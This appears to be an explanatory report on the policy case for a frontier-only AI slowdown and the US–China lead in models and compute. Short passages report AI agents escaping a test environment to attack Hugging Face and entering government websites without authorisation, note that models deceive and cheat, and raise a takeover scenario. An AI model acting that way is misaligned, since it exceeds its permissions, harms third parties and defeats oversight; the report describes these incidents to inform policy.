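# Why a slowdown limited to frontier AI is hard to sell to a US government competing with China

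## What is a frontier-only AI slowdown, and why would it fall unequally on the United States and China?

A frontier-only AI slowdown limits the development of more capable artificial intelligence models but leaves the rest of the industry free. Companies could keep making chips, building data centres and selling their existing models, but they could not build stronger ones as fast as they otherwise would. The idea won prominent supporters in the United States in 2026. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that by mid-September nearly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of development, and the heads of several of those companies had called for a slowdown. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Donald Trump opposes one because he thinks the country must not lose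 its lead over China.

The United States has more capable models than China and more of the computing power they require, so a rule against frontier work would mostly stop American work.

### The technology and the terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It includes models that a company has built but not released, which its own staff may already be using.

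Compute is the computing power developers need to build and run models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundreds of thousands, as Chhabra (2025) explained in testimony to the US Senate. The American developer Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a developer builds or improves a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and images and adjusting billions of internal settings. In a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Inference is running a finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. A frontier-only slowdown depends on this division because it lets a government restrict training while companies keep earning money from inference.

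Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a follower gain some of the leader's capability without repeating the leader's research. Anthropic alleges in a paper that Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

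Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Anthropic partly credits them for the American lead in hardware, but complains about chip smuggling and Chinese companies renting American compute in foreign data centres. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these issues because it sells models that others copy through distillation.

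### Why some people want to slow frontier development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for a slowdown because AI progress could otherwise outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they build. AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

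The other reason is an accident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faulty aims and greater abilities might be able to take over a large part of the internet's computers and keep control of them.

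A slowdown is useful only if developers can make use of the time. Amodei concedes that they could not have done so during the pauses proposed in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. This is the judgement of someone who runs one of the companies concerned, and no experiment yet shows how much an extra year would improve safety. Other supporters consider it just as important to give governments time. The plan in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, over perhaps a decade, partly so that governments can deal with job losses and with the concentration of power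 in a few companies and countries.

### The forms a slowdown can take

Many supporters prefer the word "pacing" to "pausing". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses it for moderating the time at which AI above a certain capability appears in a given jurisdiction. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and elsewhere, the proposals take several forms:

- A halt to training stops companies from improving their best models, including the unreleased ones. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers.
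- A limit on compute for research lets development continue on fewer chips. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that 70% of a company's compute should go to outside customers.
- A limit on using AI to do AI research aims at recursive self-improvement directly. Companies might have to do their research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Delayed release keeps a finished model from the public until its developer, or a regulator, is satisfied that it is safe.
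- A common ceiling is one capability or training limit that applies equally to two countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research while preserving current uses of AI.

Unlike the rest, delayed release does not slow capability progress. The developer has already built the stronger model and can keep using it, including to build the next one. The newsletter article *America First* makes the same point about coordination among American companies, which could slow public releases without slowing internal progress much. Delay does prevent outsiders from distilling the model, because they cannot query it until it is released.

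The industry has not agreed on how to measure a slowdown. Leicht asks whether to measure what models can do, how companies allocate compute, or how they divide resources between selling current models and developing new ones. Each measure misses something. The AI Futures Project admits that even if companies used every chip to serve outside customers, human researchers would still find ways to make inference more efficient, and companies might stockpile training data to use once the halt ended.

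### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI has slowed some of its own AI development. In an August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was holding back the largest reinforcement learning run it had ever planned. Its reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

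The pause was narrow, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company resumed reinforcement learning under tighter controls, but much of the work on Astra stayed suspended, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause followed the company's disclosure that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The following week OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite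 meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was presenting internal pauses and held-back models as regular ways of pacing its development.

These episodes show that a developer can stop and restart frontier training while its business carries on. They are poor evidence of how much a long slowdown would hurt a developer, since the first pause lasted only two weeks and OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming after the second. They also show, on a small scale, the problem that countries face, because OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. Days before OpenAI's August statement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).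 In a post that ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reproduces, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

### Three sources of inequality

A government could impose the same rule on all the companies in its country, but no authority governs both the United States and China. A slowdown could also hurt the United States more than China, for three reasons.

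One reason is that a US rule would bind developers in the United States but leave Chinese developers free to continue. If the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by six months, and American developers stopped while Chinese developers kept their speed, China would catch up in six months and then take the lead. In practice it would take longer, because Chinese developers get part of their speed from American work. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, since it would have no newer American models to distil and fewer American algorithms to borrow.

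A common ceiling on both countries' models could erase the American lead in models even if both complied. Suppose American developers would reach the ceiling in three months and Chinese developers are six months behind. The Americans would stop in month three, while the Chinese could legally keep improving their models until they reached the same ceiling in month nine. A higher ceiling would only delay this outcome, provided that it stayed in force long enough and China kept improving. China would draw level under a common ceiling, but it would pull ahead if only American developers slowed down and did so for too long. A common ceiling would also leave the American lead in compute intact, so American companies could run more copies of equally capable models.

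The remaining source of inequality is that a frontier-only rule restricts the activity in which the United States is strongest, but not manufacturing or the spread of existing AI through the economy, where China has put much of its effort. Beijing concentrates on rapidly integrating AI into consumer products, advanced manufacturing, surveillance and the armed forces, according to the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, which quotes one of the Council's own specialists on China's "prioritization of application". If both countries stopped improving their models, they would compete over who could make better use of the models they had.

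The evidence for this last inequality is thinner than for the other two, because the Atlantic Council's account describes a government's priorities, not its results. Leaving inference unrestricted also helps the country with the most chips, the United States. How much the inequality matters depends on how much of a country's power comes from having the best model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people who worry about a Chinese lead treat model capability as decisive and give little attention to manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. If Bauschard's doubt is justified, a frontier-only rule leaves China's strengths alone but also takes less of value from the United States, whereas if the best model does decide the contest, the United States would be giving up its most valuable advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* goes further and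 argues that the American picture of a race may misrepresent China's aims.

### Unilateral and mutual slowdowns

Public argument about slowing AI often confuses these cases. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, satirises this habit. A supporter of a pause proposes that the United States negotiate an agreement with China, with monitoring of data centres on both sides. The opponent replies that a unilateral pause would hand victory to China. The supporter tries several times to find the real objection, asking whether China would refuse to sign, or would cheat, or whether the world would lose the benefits of AI, and points out that inference could continue in both countries. Each time, the opponent argues against a unilateral pause, which nobody in the conversation has proposed.

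Alexander's supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and cites quotations as evidence. The campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop alone and fall behind. The researcher David Krueger describes companies agreeing first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

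The claim describes the campaigners fairly, but it does not cover everyone. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement, but it argues that the United States should be willing to slow its own companies first, for a limited time, and speed up again if China came close to overtaking. Its options include a temporary halt. Amodei's position is somewhere between the two. His plan has companies in democratic countries coordinate before any agreement with China, but it also requires that China not overtake them, so he wants limits on chip sales and measures against distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. American critics of unilateral slowdowns therefore have real proposals to answer, though these are more conditional than the one in the dialogue.

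The objection that China will race ahead applies fully only if China is free to do so. If both countries agree to slow down, the objection has to be that China would cheat. Its strength then depends on verification, the methods each country uses to check that the other is keeping the agreement. If one country cheated undetected, only the other would be slowing down.

Alexander's opponent also misses a better argument, which would hold even if both countries complied fully. The supporter remarks that China has a stronger incentive to pause than the United States because it is losing the race. The same reasoning explains why the United States would be reluctant, since it could lose its lead under an equal ceiling. But China has not acted as though a pause would benefit it. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this response partly to fierce opposition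 to American containment of China's economy, and thinks it could change if Chinese companies begin to see catastrophic risks in their own models.

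## How far ahead is the United States, and what is its lead made of?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. The United States has about five or six times as much compute as China, and its leading developers have at least 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts. A limit on frontier training would leave American companies with all their chips, so it matters for a slowdown how much of the lead in models comes from the lead in compute.

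### The model lead in months

The most quoted estimate of the American lead, from the research group Epoch AI, is an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below it, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four months to 14, with the longest running from OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that surpassed it, in May 2024.

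This measure gives the age of the American models that China has just matched, not the time China will need to match the newest ones. The gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so a single reading depends a lot on when it is taken.

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, and the newer evidence is mixed. A separate Epoch comparison found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. This hints at a smaller gap with China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, although some American models are too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind,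 according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

DeepSeek's model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in the company's own technical report. Developers choose which results to publish, so their figures tend to flatter their models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its published results showed the model beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Outside testers also rated Kimi K3 highly, but below GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A joint US-UK assessment found it well behind the latest American models at hacking (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

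In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead was narrowing, but by November the lead seemed to be widening. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives these scores and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. A little of the difference in scores comes from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

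Some reports describe near parity instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the top US and Chinese models 2.7% apart. The figure comes from a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The models' ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, according to Heffernan. The percentage difference means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The scale is similar to the one used in chess, and a 39-point gap means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Many everyday questions are also too easy to reveal a difference between two good models, so users can be nearly indifferent between models that are months apart on hard tasks.

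### Unreleased models

These measurements date models by public release, which probably understates the American lead. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, American developers often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Its author adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, but that is a personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies has a full list of the models they hold back.

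In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up shows clearly only when the data include unreleased models. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to three times the earlier pace.

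Faster progress also means that each month of lead represents a larger difference in ability. If American developers now do in seven months what used to take them 14, the difference in ability grows even when the lag stays at seven months.

### Counting compute

Estimates of the compute lead vary because they count different things. The lead is widest in chip production, where the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage. China has access to much more compute than it produces, according to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, have foreign factories make chips for them through intermediaries, and rent American chips in data centres abroad. When these sources are included, the American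 advantage falls to about tenfold.

Other estimates give each country's share of a total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) covers all uses of AI compute, including serving customers. A Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites covers only high-end capacity.

National compute totals can mislead, because a single developer trains each model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated some time ago that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. According to ChinaTalk, IFP's figure of 16 to one compares leading developers and includes the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. Chinese engineers give similar or larger ratios. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry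 Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security (October 2025) | High-end compute worldwide: 74% against 14% | About 5 to 1 |
| RAND (May 2025) | All national AI compute: 77% against 12% | About 6 to 1 |
| Fist and colleagues (August 2026) | Compute each country can use, including bought, smuggled and rented chips | About 10 to 1 |
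| IFP, in ChinaTalk | Compute of the leading developers, including chips rented abroad | About 16 to 1 |
| Lin, in eWeek | Compute of individual labs | 10 to 1 up to 100 to 1 |
| Fist and colleagues (August 2026) | Production of AI compute | 50 to 1 up to 100 to 1 |

It is not fully clear what the 16-to-one ratio covers. The Russian site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, describes it as the gap in training compute between the two countries. The same IFP research puts China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with about a million of them rented abroad.

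Rented chips are about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use for its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Their share is higher for advanced models because they sit in large clusters suitable for frontier training. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. If the department enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain, the 16-to-one ratio will soon be out of date.

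### How IFP gets from 16 times the compute to a lead of 6.5 months

With such a large compute lead, one might expect a model lead of more than seven months. IFP's explanation, as ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describe it, has four steps:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. Going by how scores on Epoch's index have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
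3. Distillation gives Chinese developers back about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the lag that the benchmarks show.

The arithmetic depends on the fact that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, not a fixed extra amount. If every doubling is worth the same time, then 16 times the compute is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is about 3.25 months per doubling. In general,

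lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

This also explains 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Quadrupling the chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

Under the same formula, a tenfold compute advantage would produce a lead of about 11 months, leaving only about four months for distillation to explain. The Federal Reserve's ratio of five to one would produce a lead of between seven and eight months, leaving almost nothing. Five to one is probably the wrong ratio here, since it compares countries and not developers, but the example shows that the 6.5 months depends on the assumed ratio and that nobody has observed it directly.

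Direct evidence on distillation is scarce. IFP relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025. DeepSeek had full access to both the teacher and student models, whereas a company that copies a rival's model through fake accounts lacks full access to the teacher and wants to improve a much larger student.

Other estimates are similar but vary widely. Fist and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that countering distillation would add about seven months to the lead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra, who works for Anthropic, puts the lead at six to nine months and thinks it would be around 18 without distillation. That implies distillation shortens the lead by nine to 12 months, though Anthropic has a commercial interest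 in a high estimate.

A ChinaTalk article also argues that 6.5 months understates what China gains by following. It calls this advantage "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to meet less wind. Besides distilling, a follower can read about techniques the leader has already proved, steal secrets, or wait to buy training data and reinforcement learning environments, which often become far cheaper a few months after the leading labs buy them. This is plausible, but it complicates IFP's calculation. If drafting saves China more than 6.5 months and China is still 6.5 months behind, then either its compute disadvantage alone would put it more than 13 months behind, or something else is also holding it back.

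### What distillation supplies, and what the new defences may change

Distillation saves a follower compute as well as research. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, American data centres generate the training data, and once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model. Senate testimony by Toner (2026) says Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges in three months. The Chinese government rejects the American accusations of malicious distillation.

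These numbers show how much data Chinese companies wanted, not how much it improved their models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the three earlier campaigns "very mixed", though it accepts that distillation can speed up a follower a great deal. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other companies' models, is more sceptical in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren says that copied data mostly helps to get a model started, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Beren also says that China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and that its labs distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than hiring them.

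Fist and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that distillation lets Chinese companies skip much of the expensive reinforcement learning. If they are right, cutting off distillation would set China back by months, whereas on Beren's view it would mostly cost China money, plus a delay while its developers arranged a replacement.

American developers have begun to block distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automatic classifiers to spot attempts at extraction, and check any reasoning that users send back to the models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

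Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and ChinaTalk gives reasons to agree. Grey-market sellers in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming work, because the model's edits and tests on a customer's computer stay visible and a Chinese developer can check the resulting code by running it. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, focused on programming.

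The coming months should provide better evidence than any existing estimate. If distillation narrows the gap by half a year, and the defences against it hold, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027. But it will be hard to separate the effect of the defences from that of the rule on rented chips, which took effect in the same season.

### Compute or better algorithms?

IFP's calculation treats compute as the source of the American lead. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which seems to contradict this. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building models, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders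 have usually overestimated how much compute it used.

Other evidence supports Kaplan. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and its best guess was that AI was helping with the research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score to about a sixth each year. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek's R1 and the American company xAI's Grok 3, both from early 2025, have almost the same score, 139.3 and 138.7, but Epoch estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute. R1 made up for the difference with a newer method, working through a problem step by step before it answers, which the version of Grok 3 in that comparison did not do.

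Still, if new algorithms reach China within months, they can account for most of the progress in both countries while compute accounts for most of the gap between them. Developers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test many ideas that never reach a product. Leading companies now use more of their compute to develop the next models than to serve customers, according to Fist and colleagues. Kaplan also accepts that AI research depends on compute, calling it "perhaps the most important resource." The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much a compute lead matters.

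Kaplan's statement casts more doubt on the 13-month figure. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so it is easy to misattribute gains from one to the other when calculating from past trends. The lead may also be less secure than chip counts suggest. A rival can learn a method from a published paper or a former employee, and Fist and colleagues write that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a finished model.

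### China's efficiency, talent and electricity

The argument that China will close the gap anyway usually starts with efficiency. DeepSeek said it had trained its breakthrough model for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* recounts how several other labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch thinks such imitation is probably not enough to close the gap. A lab with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect a lab with less to find better methods faster. When Chinese developers do find a better method, American developers can use it too, and usually have more chips to use it on.

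China's position in talent is stronger. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and more of them now stay. The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. This threatens the American lead, but slowly, because a fall in arrivals does not remove the people who already work in American labs.

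Researchers also need money and chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of export controls and limited capital. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, although The Next Web (2026) notes that this leaves out much of the Chinese government's spending. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear a hidden Chinese advantage often mistake resources for useful capabilities.

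Electricity is the clearest example. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54, according to SAN. Most of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but China still generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. American data centres could need 9% to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030, and a new transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build.

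For now, though, China has more electricity than it has chips to use it. Epoch estimates, according to ServerNews, that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power this year as Nvidia ships. A shortage of fast memory chips is the main obstacle to making more. Spare electricity would start to matter if China solved that shortage, or if American companies had chips they could not power.

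## What happens to the lead if the United States slows down alone?

If American developers slowed down alone, the effect on their lead would depend on how much China slowed down too, because China's speed depends partly on American progress. Opponents of a unilateral slowdown usually assume that China would keep its speed, in which case it would eventually catch up with the United States and overtake it. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said that "every month counts" and that the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

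### How China's response changes the result

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and its developers work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China continues at full speed, it makes 12 months' worth, and the lead falls to one month. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less American progress to build on, it makes nine months' worth, and the lead falls to four months.

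These speeds are illustrations, since nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other cases:

| American speed | Chinese speed | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | United States ahead by 1 month |
| Half | Three quarters | United States ahead by 4 months |
| Half | Half | United States ahead by 7 months |
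| Halted | Full | China ahead by 5 months |
| Halted | Three quarters | China ahead by 2 months |
| Halted | Half | United States ahead by 1 month |

The months in the table are months of progress at the pre-slowdown speed, while Epoch AI measures the gap in calendar months. During a slowdown, this difference could mislead a government. In the second case, China's best model at the end of the year would match the American model from eight months earlier. Epoch's measure would show the gap growing from seven months to eight, even though the American advantage in ability had shrunk by almost half.

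A US slowdown would plausibly slow China somewhat too. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the country to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. In one distillation experiment, DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own best model. The experiment shows that a weak model learns quickly from a strong one, but it doesn't show how much a model nearly as strong as its teacher would lose if the teacher stopped improving.

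ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a more realistic test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He argued that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to get ahead. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid angering the White House, according to a report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. This is one company's account of its own position, but Zhang had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the decision had set the company back.

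### What a cut in research compute would cost

Most proposals would limit what companies do with their compute, and halving a company's compute would not necessarily halve the speed at which its models improve. IFP estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, or about 3.25 months per doubling. By that rough measure, halving American research compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and quartering it would shorten the lead by about 6.5 months, as much as the entire lead that remains in IFP's calculation after distillation.

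The calculation keeps IFP's assumption that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and it assumes that the cut has had its full effect. Existing American models would stay as good as they were before the cut, but the lead would shrink over the following months as smaller training runs and fewer experiments led to weaker new models. The calculation also assumes that China's compute and its gains from drafting stay constant, and that Chinese developers divide their compute between research and customers in the same way as American ones.

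On these assumptions, a lasting cut sets the United States back a fixed number of months, whereas working at half speed can set it back up to six months every year. The calculation is optimistic here because it assumes algorithms improve at the same rate however few experiments American developers run. If fewer experiments meant fewer discoveries, the loss would keep growing for as long as the cut lasted. This is a serious weakness if Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. However, some of the missing discoveries would have reached China too.

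The amount of lead gained from each doubling of compute is also uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, each doubling adds 3.6 to 7.2 months, so halving research compute could shorten the lead by twice as much as IFP's figures imply.

Alexander uses the comparison to defend much milder rules than a slowdown. The American safety bills he discusses would mostly require companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for future rules on outside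 audits and tracking chips. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of around three days at 3.25 months per doubling.

Even if Alexander's figure of 1% were too low by a factor of ten, the United States would lose about two weeks of its lead. By contrast, he says selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold. A drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by about 7.5 months by the same arithmetic. His estimate is a good answer to people who say any safety rule would lose the race, but it is of little use for judging a rule intended to slow development.

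### How the AI Futures Project would slow American companies

The AI Futures Project has published some of the most detailed designs for such rules. One would require companies to reserve at least 70% of their compute for outside customers. It would also bar them from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a company could get around the requirement by paying a customer to generate training data with the company's models and send it back.

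A second floor would reserve at least 25% of compute for safety research with published code and results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities work because many projects are both. Publication is meant to make the distinction less important, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group suggests starting at about 5%, where even complete misuse would do little harm, and raising the floor once the system works. Auditors with access similar to employees' would check how companies used their chips.

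Publication has a drawback if only one country adopts the rule, because Chinese developers could read the results too. The proposal would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors would make sure that companies published any progress in capabilities. The group recommends complete openness about AI research only as part of an international agreement.

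Together the two floors would leave 5% of compute for improving models. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, making the effective share 10%. To turn this into months of lead, one needs to know how much compute companies use for research now. According to the Hindustan Times article, American companies spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether this counts the compute that serves customers, but Fist and colleagues also found that leading companies use more compute to develop models than to serve users. Taking half as the starting point gives these costs:

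| Rule | Share left for improving models | Cost to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for customers | 30% | About 2.4 months |
| 70% for customers, 5% for published safety research | 25% | About 3.3 months |
| 70% and 25%, with the assumed benefit from safety research | 10% in effect | About 7.5 months |
| 70% and 25%, without that benefit | 5% | About 10.8 months |

The full design would therefore delay the United States by more than its measured lead of about seven months, although the milder versions would not. The actual delay could be longer, since companies probably use more than half of their compute for research today.

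If the full design set the United States back 10.8 months, the likely result would be rough parity with China rather than a Chinese lead of almost four months. With a tenth of their present research compute, the leading American developers would still have about 1.6 times as much as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about two months if China had no help from drafting. Drafting could close that gap, but Chinese developers cannot copy a model that nobody has built. To move clearly ahead, China would have to add compute faster than the United States or find better methods of its own.

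The AI Futures Project's rule allows AI research to use only models at least nine months old, but it does not limit compute. Today's best Chinese models are roughly as good as American models of that age, if we add ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models to the measured gap. American researchers would therefore work with AI assistants no better than those their Chinese rivals already have, although they could run many more of them.

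The group likes that under this rule companies would release models to the public before using them in their own research, giving society more time to respond. But this could weaken the American lead, because a Chinese company with a proxy account could use a new American model for AI research months before the company that built it was allowed to.

The two approaches would also slow progress at different times. The group's modelling suggests that a fixed compute floor would gain most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group considers this a flaw, because time is more valuable later, when the risk is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. The model-age rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress as AI took over more of the research.

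### A complete halt

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it gives no calculation for this. Since the group puts the current lead at four to eight months, its estimate implies that China would progress at one third to two thirds of its present speed.

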